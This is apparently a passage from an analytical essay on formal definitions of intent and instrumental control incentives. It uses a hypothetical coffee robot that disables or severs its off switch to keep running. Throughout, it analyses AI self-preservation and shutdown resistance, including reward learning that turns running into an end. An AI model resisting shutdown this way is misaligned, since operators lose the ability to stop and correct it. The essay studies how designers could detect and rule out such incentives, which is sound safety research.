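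Corollary 8 adds that if an outcome would be the same in some setting under every policy, the agent does not intentionally cause it in that setting with any of them. Suppose an electrician has already disconnected the coffee robot's switch and the robot knows it. The robot now runs in every setting whatever it does, so leaving the wire alone is worth 10 and cutting it is worth 9. A robot that maximises expected utility won't cut it. If the robot cuts it anyway, perhaps because somebody has offered it a good price for copper, it can't be doing so with the intention of keeping itself running. No guarantee of running, in any set of settings, would make a difference to its choice. (A robot that wrongly believed the switch to be live could have that intention, because the test uses the robot's own model.)

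Corollary 8 is slightly too strong, because an agent sometimes has to act to keep things as they are. Suppose the espresso machine has blown a fuse and the only spare is in the robot's own power supply. For a penalty of 1, the robot can move its fuse to the machine and bridge the gap in its own circuit with a paper clip. Its only alternative is to do nothing, in which case there is no coffee. The robot keeps running either way, so Corollary 8 implies that it can't intentionally keep itself running by making the swap.

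Definition 6 gives a different answer. The swap is worth 9, and doing nothing is worth 0. The table shows what doing nothing would be worth with various guarantees.

| Guaranteed | What happens if the robot does nothing | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| The fuse is in the machine | There is no paper clip, so the robot stops | 0 |
| The robot runs | The machine has no fuse | 0 |
| Both | The robot makes coffee | 10 |

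The two outcomes form a minimal set, so the robot intentionally keeps itself running. Most people would agree, since the purpose of the paper clip was to keep the robot running.

Theorem 7 still holds in this case. Halpern's definition lets us hold the fuse fixed in its actual position, and with the fuse in the machine, doing nothing would have stopped the robot. The swap is therefore an actual cause of the robot's running, just as Suzy's throw was an actual cause of the broken glass. The published proof of the corollary doesn't account for holding other variables fixed in this way. The corollary does hold whenever the outcome forms a minimal set by itself. It also holds for the disconnected switch, because no combination of guarantees could stop the robot there.

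*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses the link between intention and causation as part of an account of deception. Under this account, deception requires intent, so a system that misleads someone by accident has not deceived them.

### Two operators

The converse of Theorem 7 does not hold. An agent's decision can cause an outcome that the agent welcomes without the agent intending it under Definition 6. For example, suppose the coffee robot has two operators. The first presses the button with probability 0.32 and the second with probability 0.08. They never both press it, so the chance that somebody does is still 0.4. Disabling the switch is still worth 9, and leaving it alone 6.

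| Settings in which we guarantee running | Leave the switch |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Only if the second operator presses | 6.8 |
| Only if the first operator presses | 9.2 |
| If either operator presses | 10 |

If the robot is guaranteed to keep running in just the setting where the first operator presses the button, the result is 6 + 0.32 × 10 = 9.2, which is more than 9. That setting forms a minimal set by itself, and no minimal set contains the setting where the second operator presses. So if the second operator presses the button and nothing happens, the robot did not intentionally keep itself running, even though it kept running only because it had cut the wire.

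This verdict has some merit. Resisting the second operator gains the robot 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 in expectation, which is less than the 1 it loses by cutting the wire, so it wouldn't have cut the wire because of the second operator alone. The robot is a little like someone who takes a job for the salary and is glad to find a good bakery next door. She would have taken the job without the bakery and wouldn't have taken it for the bakery alone, so it seems wrong to say that she took it in order to buy pastries.

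We can also use the verdict to identify which operator's promise would make the robot leave the switch alone. If the first operator promised never to press the button and the robot believed it, leaving the switch alone would be worth 9.2, and the robot would do so. The same promise from the second operator would not change the robot's behavior, because leaving the switch alone would be worth only 6.8.

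Changing the penalty for cutting the wire shows that the rule behind the verdict is fairly sensible, even though the results look erratic at first.

| Cost of disabling | Disable the switch | Leave it, running guaranteed against the first operator | Leave it, running guaranteed against the second | Does the robot intend to resist the second? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 6.8 | Yes |
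| 1 | 9 | 9.2 | 6.8 | No |
| 3.5 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 6.8 | Yes |

If the penalty for cutting the wire is 0.5, the second operator alone would be reason enough for the robot to cut it. If the penalty is 3.5, neither operator alone would be reason enough, so the robot needs both reasons. If the penalty is 1, the second operator is neither enough nor needed. Definition 6 leaves out resistance to the second operator only in cases of this last kind.

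Still, the analogy with the bakery is imperfect, because pastries and a salary are different things, whereas both operators threaten the robot with the same shutdown by the same button. Most people would say the robot cut the wire to avoid being switched off, without adding "by the first operator". Definition 6 puts resistance to the second operator in the same class as the snap of the wire, even though this resistance is worth 0.8 to the robot and the snap is worth nothing.

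The case also bears on Ward and colleagues' claim that under Definition 6 an intended outcome may have any probability above zero. The claim is a reply to Ashton's point, in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, that an unlikely result can still be directly intended. Ashton's example is an assassin who fires from so far away that a hit is improbable, but hits. The assassin should count as having intended the hit, since otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity.

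That is right about the assassin, who fires only to hit the target and would have no reason to fire if the target were certain to die in just those settings where the bullet would hit. But an outcome's probability also affects how much it matters relative to the agent's other reasons. The second operator's presses are excluded because they are rare and the first operator's are common. A robot could therefore resist any number of unlikely operators "unintentionally", as long as one likely operator gave it enough reason to resist.

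Under Ashton's own definition of direct intent, someone intends a foreseeable result of a free action if they aimed at it, or if they had an alternative that they could foresee was less likely to cause it. Leaving the switch alone is less likely to keep the robot running when the second operator presses, so the definition would count this resistance as intended. Applied literally, though, the second condition also makes the snap intentional, since leaving the wire alone is less likely to produce a snap, and the definition would then no longer separate aims from side effects.

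A more serious worry about Definition 6 is that its result for the second operator depends on how finely the modeller divides up the background facts. Suppose the model also records the minute at which an operator presses. There are 40 possible minutes, each with probability 0.01. The first operator is on duty for 32 of them and the second for the other 8. The robot doesn't care about the time, and each operator is as likely to press as before.

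If the robot is guaranteed to be running in any 30 of these minutes, leaving the switch alone is worth 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 9, which is exactly enough. With any 29, it is worth 8.9, which is too little. Every set of 30 minutes is therefore minimal. One such set contains all 8 of the second operator's minutes and 22 of the first operator's, so each of the second operator's minutes belongs to a minimal set. Adding a clock, with no other change, therefore means that the robot intends to resist the second operator, which it did not intend before.

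The earlier defence doesn't help here. No single minute is sufficient or necessary to make the robot cut the wire, but the robot intends to resist in all of them. So the exclusion of the second operator comes from sorting the presses into one large group and one small one, not from a stable fact about the robot's reasons.

This is a defect, but a limited one. Leaving the switch alone is worth 6 if we guarantee nothing and 10 if we guarantee that the robot keeps running in every setting. However we divide up the settings, we can start from the full guarantee and remove settings until removing any more would bring the value below 9. At least one setting must remain, so there is always some setting in which the robot intends to keep running.

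Ward and colleagues use the same argument to prove in general that if an agent intends to affect a variable in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense, it intentionally causes that variable's outcome in at least one setting (Proposition 9). We can therefore rely on Definition 6 when we ask whether the robot cut the wire to stay on. If the second operator asks whether it did so to stay on against them in particular, the answer may depend on whether the modeller included a clock.

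## Staying on as a means, as an end, or only as an incentive

We can use Definition 6 to conclude that the coffee robot cut its wire in order to keep running, but not to determine why it wanted to keep running. Once someone else has promised to make the coffee, a robot that runs only for the sake of the coffee has no reason to resist shutdown, but a robot that values running for its own sake still does.

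We may not be able to tell these robots apart by watching them, since both cut the wire. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, makes the general point that agents that preserve themselves as an end can behave the same way as agents that do so as a means. But they may behave differently if we change what they can rely on.

### Two guarantees

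Suppose a neighbour promises to bring the coffee whatever happens to the robot. As we saw earlier, leaving the switch alone is then worth 10 and disabling it is worth 9, so the robot leaves the switch alone. It would do the same if we guaranteed that it keeps running.

A second robot is like the first, except that it gets 5 extra whenever it keeps running, with or without coffee. For this robot, disabling the switch is worth 10 + 5 − 1 = 14, and leaving it alone is worth 0.6 × 15 = 9. If the neighbour promises coffee, leaving the switch alone is worth 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 13. That is still less than 14, so the robot disables the switch.

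| Guaranteed | First robot leaves the switch | First robot disables it | Second robot leaves the switch | Second robot disables it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| Coffee | 10 | 9 | 13 | 14 |
| Running | 10 | 9 | 15 | 14 |

Either robot would stop resisting shutdown if it were guaranteed to keep running. Guaranteeing coffee would stop only the first, because running is its means to coffee. The second robot wants something else from running, which the neighbour can't provide.

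A robot may pass this test even if it values running for its own sake. Suppose the bonus for running is 2 instead of 5. With coffee guaranteed, disabling the switch is worth 11 and leaving it alone is worth 11.2, so the robot leaves it alone. Disabling the switch raises the chance of running by 0.4 but subtracts 1 from the payoff, so the robot will do it for the bonus alone only if the bonus is above 2.5. If disabling the switch subtracted just 0.1, a bonus above 0.25 would be enough. A test for a weak attachment to running should therefore subtract little for resisting.

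A robot may also fail the test without valuing running for its own sake. A third robot gets no bonus for running, but it washes the cups if it keeps running, and clean cups are worth 5 to it. With coffee guaranteed, it gets 14 by disabling the switch and 13 by leaving it alone, just as the second robot does. It stops resisting only if we guarantee clean cups as well, which makes leaving the switch alone worth 15.

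If a robot keeps resisting shutdown when coffee is guaranteed, we can conclude only that running gets it something besides coffee. To show that running is an end in itself, we would have to guarantee everything else the robot cares about that depends on its running. That is easy in a model with four variables, but experiments on language models can only approximate it. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that the evidence cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler behaviour that the test scenarios trigger.

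### How a means can become an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes how someone could accidentally build a robot that gets 5 for running, by using a program that infers what people want by observing their choices.

Suppose someone compares two short recordings of a robot, one that ends with it still running and one that ends with it switched off. The person may choose the first because a running robot will soon make coffee. Common learning methods assume that people judge a recording only by the rewards within it, so a program that uses such a method will treat running as rewarding in itself.

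Marklund and colleagues express the degree of confusion as a number β between 0 and 1. Apart from a change of scale, the learned reward for a state is (1 − β) times its true reward plus β times its value, which includes the rewards the person expects to follow. For a single errand, running has a true reward of 0 but a value of 10, because it leads to coffee, which has a true reward and a value of 10. If β is 0.5, the learned reward is 5 for running and 10 for coffee, as it is for the second robot.

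The consequences can be worse than a little extra resistance. Marklund and colleagues discuss a 2018 experiment in which an agent learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward function gave it reward for being in a promising position, so it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also prove that in a simple three-state model, any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, can lead to the worst possible average reward if the true goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

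They apply the idea to shutdown with a perverse example. Suppose people want an agent to shut down. Steps towards shutdown are then useful, so the learned reward function may reward the agent for taking them. The agent may do best by staying on and collecting these rewards forever.

Marklund and colleagues describe this agent as treating self-preservation as an end in itself. Under the guarantee test, however, running is still a means, because the agent would have no reason to stay on if it could count on the same payments after shutdown. The agent has instead mistaken taking steps towards shutdown for an end.

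### The coffee that the second robot does not intend

Oddly, the second robot's bonus means that, under Definition 4.4, the robot intends to affect whether it runs but not whether there is coffee. Guaranteeing only that it runs raises the value of leaving the switch from 9 to 15, which is enough. Guaranteeing only coffee raises the value to 13, which is too little. Guaranteeing both gives 15, but we can then drop the coffee without changing the result, so coffee belongs to no minimal set.

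The first robot intended to get coffee. The second robot values coffee as much as the first does, and twice as much as it values running, but it does not intend to get coffee, because we gave it a further reason to cut the wire.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the same problem in an example they credit to Sander Beckers. A student can choose to study for an exam. If she studies, she gets good grades, which get her a job. Studying lowers her utility by 1, and the grades and the job each raise it by 10, so her total utility is 19 if she studies and 0 if she doesn't.

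If we guarantee her the job, not studying is worth 10, and she still studies. If we guarantee her good grades, she also gets the job, so not studying is worth 20 and she stops studying. Good grades therefore form a minimal set by themselves, and the job isn't in any minimal set. The definition implies that she intends to get good grades but not to get a job, although either would have been reason enough to study.

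They fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment she gets from good grades. The grades are then worth nothing to her in themselves, and the accomplishment is worth 10. Guaranteeing either the accomplishment or the job makes not studying worth 10, and guaranteeing both makes it worth 20. The two form a minimal set, so she intends to get the job after all. She still intends to get the grades, because guaranteeing them brings both the accomplishment and the job.

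The remedy also works for the second robot. Let running produce "satisfaction", and let the robot get its 5 for satisfaction instead of for running.

| Guaranteed | Leave the switch | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 11 | 14 |
| Coffee | 13 | 14 |
| Satisfaction and coffee | 15 | 14 |

Satisfaction and coffee now form a minimal set, so the robot intends to affect whether there is coffee.

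However, this model makes running a means to satisfaction rather than an end, just as running is a means to clean cups for the third robot. The two models have the same structure and numbers. They differ only in that somebody else could wash the cups, whereas it is hard to see how a robot could have the satisfaction of running while switched off. Adding the extra variable restores the right intention but hides whether running is a means or an end, so it makes sense to check that first.

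Under Definition 6, we can make the robot intend the coffee again without adding a variable, by recording the minute at which the operator presses the button. Suppose there are again 40 possible minutes, each with probability 0.01. If we guarantee running in 33 of them and coffee in one other, leaving the switch alone is worth 9 + 33 × 0.15 + 0.1 = 14.05. Dropping the coffee lowers this to 13.95, and dropping any one minute of running lowers it to 13.9. Both values are below 14, so the set is minimal and the robot intends the coffee in that minute. Recording the minute seems unlikely to give a robot an interest in coffee, which suggests that the intention was missing before because of how the definition handles overlapping reasons, not because of anything about the robot.

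### The incentive to control a variable

An intention explains why an agent chose its policy. Before an agent has done anything, a designer might instead ask which variables an optimal agent's decision can affect its utility through. Everitt and colleagues address this question, and say that the agent has an instrumental control incentive on each of those variables.

Let π* be an optimal policy, U the agent's utility, and X the variable in question. Let X_d be the value X would have taken if the agent had made the decision d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*,

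E_π*[U with X set to X_d | what the agent observed] ≠ E_π*[U | what the agent observed].

The original definition leaves open whether this must hold for some decision d or for all of them. It can't hold for all of them, because the two sides are equal when d is the decision the agent makes anyway. When Ward and colleagues restate the definition, they specify that it need only hold for some d.

On the left-hand side, the agent makes one decision, but X takes the value it would have had if the agent had made another. In a later essay in the series on causality and AI, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this by imagining two copies of the agent's decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy would change the agent's utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on X.

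For the original coffee robot, disabling the switch is optimal and gives an expected utility of 9. Suppose the robot disables the switch, but "running" takes the value it would have had if the robot had left the switch alone. The robot then stops whenever the operator presses the button, and it still loses 1 for cutting the wire, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. Because this differs from 9, the robot has an incentive on running. It has no incentive on the snap of the wire, because silencing the snap would leave its expected utility at 9.

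In the guarantee test for intention, we change the decision and keep the variable as it was, whereas in the test for an incentive, we keep the decision and change the variable to what another decision would have produced. The two tests can give different results if we raise the penalty for disabling the switch from 1 to 5, which makes leaving it alone the better choice (6 against 5).

| Cost of disabling | Chosen act | Its utility | Chosen act, running as under the other act | Other act, running as under the chosen act |
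|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disable | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | Leave | 6 | 10 | 1 |

The robot has an incentive to affect whether it runs if the fourth column differs from the third, which it does in both rows. It intends to affect whether it runs only if the fifth column is at least as large as the third, which is true only in the first row.

When disabling the switch carries a penalty of 5, the robot would gain 4 if it could keep running without the penalty, so it still has an incentive to keep running. But it leaves the switch alone and accepts that the operator may stop it. No guarantee about running or coffee would make cutting the wire as good as leaving it, so the robot does not intend to stay on. If we added a variable for the penalty, the robot would count as intending to avoid it.

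*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a further reason not to infer resistance from an incentive. Even if an agent prefers, all things considered, to continue, it can resist shutdown only if some available action could affect the interruption and its policy takes that action. For example, a coffee robot without arms might benefit greatly from a broken off switch but be unable to break it.

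An agent can have an incentive on running without having an incentive to keep running. For example, a robot might get 10 for being switched off and nothing for coffee. It can press its own off button, which subtracts 1 from its utility, or wait and hope that the operator switches it off, which happens with probability 0.4. Pressing the button has an expected utility of 9, and waiting has an expected utility of 4. If the robot pressed the button but "running" took the value it would have had if the robot had waited, the expected utility would be 3. The robot therefore has an instrumental control incentive on running, as does the robot that cuts its wire.

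The guarantee test does show the difference. If this robot were guaranteed to be off, waiting would be worth 10, so it would not press the button, which means it intends to be off.

### What a diagram can show

A designer often doesn't have the probabilities and utilities needed to calculate an incentive, but the diagram alone may be enough to rule one out. A diagram "admits" an incentive if the incentive exists for at least one choice of functions and probabilities. By Theorem 18 of Everitt and colleagues, a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a path along the arrows from the decision, through X, to a utility variable.

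The first of the theorem's two halves, called soundness, is that there can be an incentive on X only if a path leads from the decision through X to utility. If no path leads from the decision to X, X takes the same value whatever the agent decides. If no path leads from X to utility, changing X doesn't change utility. In either case the two sides of the formula are equal, whatever numbers we put into the model.

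The second half, called completeness, is that wherever there is a path, some model with that diagram has the incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove this by building such a model. The agent chooses 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and the last is the utility. All other variables are 0. The agent chooses 1 and gets 1, but if X behaved as if the agent had chosen 0, the agent would get 0. So no stricter rule that uses only the diagram is sound.

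Completeness does not mean that a path always creates an incentive. The coffee robot's diagram has a path through "running", but if the operator never presses the button, the robot keeps running whatever it does, so it has no incentive on "running". It also has no such incentive if coffee is worth nothing to it.

The incentive can also cancel out. Suppose that, as before, the robot loses 1 for disabling the switch, and that it also loses some amount if it keeps running after the operator has pressed the button. With each of the penalties below, the robot does best by leaving the switch alone.

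| Penalty for running after a press | Leave the switch | Leave it, but run as if it were disabled |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 6 | 5.2 |

The diagram is the same in all three rows. With a penalty of 8, the robot would gain by running after a press, and with a penalty of 12 it would lose. A penalty of exactly 10 cancels the value of the coffee, so the robot has no incentive either to keep running or to stop. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that purely graphical results can't be used to compare the strength of incentives.

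Soundness is therefore the more useful half of the theorem for a designer, because it allows some incentives to be ruled out without any numbers. *MONA* (2025) uses it to compare two methods of training an agent that acts in several steps. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has an incentive on the states and rewards of every later step. Under the proposed method, each action earns only an immediate reward and an approval reward, so the agent has an incentive on the current step's state and rewards but not on those of later steps. Whether the agent is still running ten steps later would then no longer matter to its present choice.

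### The same criterion for intention

Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion. Their Theorem 10 proves the soundness half, that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome of X, there is a path from its decision through X to utility. The proof uses minimality, as the proof of Theorem 7 did. If the decision can't affect X, or X can't affect utility, then guaranteeing X makes no difference to the agent's utility, so no minimal set contains it. This is why the snap of the wire was a side effect regardless of the numbers we chose.

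Theorem 11 establishes completeness by showing that, for any diagram with such a path, there are functions, probabilities, a policy and a setting for which the agent intentionally causes an outcome of X. The proof again uses a chain in which each variable passes on a high or low value. The agent chooses "high", while every policy in the reference set chooses "low". If X were guaranteed to be high, the alternatives would give the agent just as much utility as its own policy.

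Ward and colleagues call this a key result, showing that their notion of intention corresponds to instrumental goals. That seems too strong. The theorems show that the diagrams that allow an incentive are the same ones that allow an intention. They don't show that an agent with one has the other, and the robot discussed earlier has an incentive on running but no intention to run.

An agent can also have the intention without the incentive. Suppose a robot can't reach its switch but can call a helper at a cost of 1. The helper will guard the switch, and if the robot stops anyway, the helper will make the coffee. Calling is worth 9 and not calling is worth 6. If running were guaranteed, not calling would be worth 10, so the robot calls the helper with the intention of staying on. But if the robot called and running still took the value it would have had without the call, the helper would make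 the coffee and the robot would still get 9, so it has no instrumental control incentive on running.

It's debatable whether this robot intends to stay on, since once the helper had arrived, it would get its coffee whether or not it kept running. But a designer who relied on the formula would conclude that running didn't matter to the robot, even though a promise to keep it running would have stopped it from calling the guard. To rule out both the incentive and the intention, the designer would have to remove every path from the robot's decision to its utility that passes through "running".

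## Telling intended resistance from a side effect

Side effects are easiest to recognise when no causal path leads from them to the agent's utility. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would. If the insurance company were certain to pay him anyway, he would leave the garage alone. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire for the money. So he intends to collect the insurance but not to destroy the car.

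This case is clear because Bob gains nothing from the loss of the car. Suppose instead that Alice always parks across his drive, and he is pleased that she will have to stop. The loss of the car is now a side effect he welcomes, and it is less obvious whether he intends it. A disabled off switch is often a side effect of this second kind, because a robot with a task to finish usually gains something when nobody can stop it.

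### A short cut through the cable

Suppose the coffee robot has two routes to the kitchen. The short route goes up a steep ramp, where the robot's wheels will cut the off switch's cable. The energy used on the ramp lowers the robot's payoff by 0.6. The long route leaves the cable intact, but the delay lowers the payoff by 2. Coffee is still worth 10. The robot knows all this when it chooses but, as before, it doesn't know whether the operator will press the button.

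Taking the short route cuts the cable, so nobody can stop the robot, and the route is worth 10 − 0.6 = 9.4. The long route is worth 9.8 − 2 = 7.8 if the operator presses the button with probability 0.02, and 9 − 2 = 7 if the probability is 0.10. The robot takes the short route in both cases. The table shows what the long route would be worth if we guaranteed one or both of the short route's advantages.

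| Guaranteed on the long route | Operator presses with probability 0.02 | Operator presses with probability 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| No delay | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| A cut cable | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| No delay and a cut cable | 10 | 10 |

When the probability of a press is 0.02, guaranteeing that there is no delay is enough to bring the long route above 9.4. The cut cable is not in any minimal set, so it is a side effect under Definition 4.4. When the probability is 0.10, neither guarantee is enough alone, but the two together are. The cut cable is now part of a minimal set, so the robot intends it.

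The verdict changes when p, the probability of a press, rises above 0.06. Without its delay, the long route is worth 10 × (1 − p), which is at least 9.4 when p is at most 0.06. Cutting the cable is worth 10p to the robot, because it saves the coffee whenever the operator presses. Above 0.06, this is more than the 0.6 the robot loses by climbing the ramp, so it would climb the ramp to cut the cable even if doing so saved no time.

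These figures apply when each effect is guaranteed in every setting. Definition 6 also allows an effect to be guaranteed in only some settings. Under that definition, the verdict changes at 0.05 if the model records only whether the operator presses, and it can change earlier still if the modeller divides the settings more finely.

### Would it have gone that way anyway?

Suppose that the probability of a press is 0.10 and an electrician moves the cable off the ramp. The short route is now worth 9 − 0.6 = 8.4, and the long one is still worth 7, so the robot would take the short route even if doing so left the switch working. That it would have acted the same way without this effect suggests that cutting the cable was only a welcome side effect, whereas under the guarantee test it counts as intended.

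The best argument for the guarantee test comes from what happens when the operator tries to fix the problem. Suppose the operator unlocks a door on the long route so that it no longer causes any delay. If the robot expects a press with probability 0.02, it will use the door, because 9.8 is more than 9.4, and the cable will be safe. If it expects a press with probability 0.10, it will still go up the ramp and cut the cable, because 9.0 is less than 9.4. In that second case, an operator who unlocked the door after being told that the cut cable was only a side effect of the robot's hurry would have failed to protect the cable.

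Asking whether an agent would have acted without the effect also gives the wrong answer when the agent has more reasons than it needs. Louis wanted both Rufus and Sibella dead, but he would have planted a bomb that could kill only one of them, since that was worth 50 − 20 = 30 to him. If we ask about each death separately, we have to conclude that he intended neither. The robot is in the same position when the probability of a press is 0.10. If the ramp saved no time, the short route would be worth 7.4, still more than 7. By the same reasoning, the robot isn't trying to save time either, so it has no reason left for climbing the ramp.

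Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives a version of the question that avoids this problem. The agent keeps its chosen policy, but the variables in some set take the values they would have had under the alternative policy. The agent has "subtractive intent" to influence those variables if this change makes the chosen policy no better than the alternative, and no smaller set would do the same. Carey calls the intention found by the guarantee test "additive intent", because that test adds the effects to the alternative policy instead of removing them from the chosen one.

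When the probability of a press is 0.10, taking away either the saved time or the cut cable leaves the short route ahead, but taking away both reduces its expected utility to 6.4, below the other route's 7. The robot therefore has subtractive intent to cut the cable. When the probability is 0.02, taking away the saved time alone puts the short route behind (7.4 against 7.8), so the cut cable is a side effect. The subtractive verdict also changes at 0.06. The additive and subtractive versions always agree when each effect adds a fixed amount to the agent's expected utility, regardless of the other effects.

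Additive and subtractive intent can differ when one effect is a substitute for another. The robot that called a helper had additive intent to keep running. But calling would have been just as worthwhile even if it had done nothing to keep the robot running, because the helper would still have made the coffee. The robot therefore had subtractive intent to get coffee but not to keep running.

### The case for calling it a bonus

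The main counterargument is that the verdict depends on the ramp. In the next table, the probability of a press stays at 0.10, so the cut cable is always worth 1 to the robot, and only the energy that the ramp takes varies.

| Energy cost of the ramp | Short route | Long route with no delay | Long route with a cut cable | Does the robot intend to cut the cable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 8.0 | Yes |
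| 1.5 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 8.0 | No |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 8.0 | Yes |

As with the two operators, the guarantee test leaves out an effect that is neither enough by itself nor needed. Asking whether the robot would have acted without the effect gives the same results in the last two rows but a different one in the first, where either effect alone would be enough.

If the ramp required no energy, the robot would intend to cut the cable however unlikely a press was. That is hard to accept. Suppose a woman drives to work by the faster of two roads, which also has a slightly better view. If the roads were equally fast, she would choose the one with the view, but it seems wrong to say that she takes it for the view when she takes it to save time.

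The doctrine of double effect has led philosophers to look closely at effects that influence a choice without being its aim. On one version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a reason that justifies causing a harm as a side effect may not justify causing the same harm as a means. Kamm criticises the traditional prohibition on intending harm in *Failures of Just War Theory*. Kamm has also proposed a "doctrine of triple effect", which distinguishes acting *in order to* bring about an effect from acting *because* the action will have that effect.

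In Kamm's best-known illustration, someone gives a party so that she and her friends can have fun. She wouldn't give it if she had to clean up the mess alone, but she expects her friends to feel indebted and help. She gives the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel indebted.

The guarantee test makes the same distinction. Suppose the fun is worth 10 to her and cleaning up alone is worth −12. The party is then worth 10 with her friends' help and −2 without it. If we guarantee that her friends feel indebted whether or not she gives a party, giving no party is worth 0, with no fun and nothing to clean, so she still prefers to give one. If we guarantee the fun, giving no party is worth 10, so she no longer has a reason to give one. She therefore intends the fun and not the indebtedness. But she would not have acted without the indebtedness, so it counts as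 one of her aims under both the simple question and subtractive intent.

Judith Jarvis Thomson's Loop Case is harder for the doctrine of double effect. In this version of the trolley problem, the side track curves back to the five people, so a diverted trolley would kill them if hitting the man on the side track didn't stop it. Many people still think the bystander may divert the trolley, although the five survive only because it hits him. Liao (2008) explains in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* that the case calls the doctrine of double effect into question, and that Kamm appeals to the distinction between "because of" and "in order to" to account for our judgement.

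Here, too, the guarantee test can support Kamm. With the same utilities as in the original trolley problem, diverting the trolley is worth 5 − 1 = 4. Suppose the bystander does nothing, but the trolley is guaranteed not to reach the five from the front. It won't reach them from behind either, because nobody has sent it round the loop, so doing nothing is worth 5. That guarantee alone makes doing nothing better than diverting, and hitting the man belongs to no minimal set. This result depends on having separate variables for the two dangers. In a cruder diagram, where the five survive only if the main track is clear and the trolley hits the man, the bystander would intend the hit.

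Kamm's distinction doesn't settle the case of the cut cable, though. The hostess needs her friends to feel indebted, and the bystander needs the trolley to hit the man. When the probability of a press is 0.10, the robot doesn't need the cable to break. The break gives it a second reason for a choice it would have made anyway.

*Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010) follows Kamm in distinguishing the effects an agent intends from the effects that motivate the action. It defends a strict definition of intention: people intend an effect only if it is their end or they believe it is part of the causal sequence that will lead to their end. The robot's end is coffee. Nine times in ten the operator won't press the button, so the broken cable will play no part in making the coffee. On a literal reading, the robot therefore has a motive to cut the cable but doesn't intend to.

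However, this would also imply that the original coffee robot didn't intend to disable its switch. That robot disabled it on purpose when the operator was 40 per cent likely to press, so it too thought that its precaution would probably make no difference. We could instead count as intended any effect that *might* help to bring about the end, but then the robot on the ramp would intend to cut the cable even when the probability of a press was 0.02.

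The guarantee test gives an operator the more useful answer about the ramp because it correctly predicts whether removing the delay will save the cable. But its yes-or-no answer doesn't show how much cutting the cable matters to the robot. The cut is worth 0.2 and 1 to the robot at the two probabilities, and from these values the operator can see how much the robot would give up to cut a cable that wasn't in its way.

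### Oblique intention

The law can hold people responsible for side effects without deciding whether they welcomed them. Lawyers distinguish direct intention, which covers what a person aims to bring about, from oblique or indirect intention, which covers side effects the person knew were practically certain. The standard example is a man who bombs his own plane for the insurance money. He doesn't want the passengers to die, but he knows they will if the bomb explodes.

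Ashton shows that the deaths don't count as intended under the guarantee test. Suppose the insurance money is worth 100 to the bomber, an afternoon's shopping is worth 1, and the deaths have some negative value to him. If he were guaranteed the money, he would go shopping instead of planting the bomb. If only the deaths were guaranteed, he would still plant the bomb to get the money, so the deaths are a side effect, like Alice's car.

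This is correct as a finding about his aims, but Ashton argues that the law can't consider only aims. Otherwise, anyone accused of a crime could claim to have intended something else and caused the criminal result only as a side effect. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* adds a reason specific to algorithms, which are more likely to cause criminal harm as a side effect than to aim at it, because they pursue a single objective and lack common sense.

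Courts in England and Wales allow a jury to find that a defendant intended to kill if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised this. The nearest equivalent in the US Model Penal Code is acting "knowingly". A test based only on certainty would let off a man whose bomb probably won't explode, so the Law Commission, which advises on English law reform, suggested asking what would happen in the ordinary course of events if he achieved his purpose.

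Ashton's formal definition covers both situations. Suppose an agent intends an outcome o by doing a, and let s be some other outcome, separate from o. The agent obliquely intends s, at a confidence level C between 0 and 1, if either

(a) P(s, given a) > C; or

(b) P(s and o, given a) / P(o, given a) > C.

Clause (a) covers side effects that are nearly certain to follow from the action, and clause (b) covers those that are nearly certain if the agent gets what it wants. Ashton's example for (b) is a bomber who wants to collect insurance and whose bomb has a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding. The passengers will probably survive, so (a) is not met. But whenever he collects the insurance, the passengers have died, so the fraction in (b) is 1 and he obliquely intends their deaths.

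The definition is easier to apply than the guarantee test because neither clause mentions the agent's utility function. We can use clause (a) without knowing what the agent was aiming at, as long as it was aiming at something else.

Recognising oblique intention is one of twelve requirements that Ashton sets for a definition of intent suitable for algorithms. Ward and colleagues discuss seven of them and argue that their definition meets the rest, but it deliberately leaves this one out by defining only direct intention. Another requirement is temporal consistency, which means that what an agent intended depends on the moment when it acted. If avoiding shutdown was only a side effect of the robot going to the kitchen, it doesn't become intended when the robot gets there and learns that the operator had pressed the button.

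Taking the short route is certain to cut the cable, so clause (a) holds at any confidence level. When the probability of a press is 0.02, the robot obliquely intends to cut the cable. Above 0.06, it directly intends to cut it, and the definition no longer counts the cut as oblique. The 0.06 threshold now separates oblique from direct intention, so a rule that covered both would apply to the robot on either side of it.

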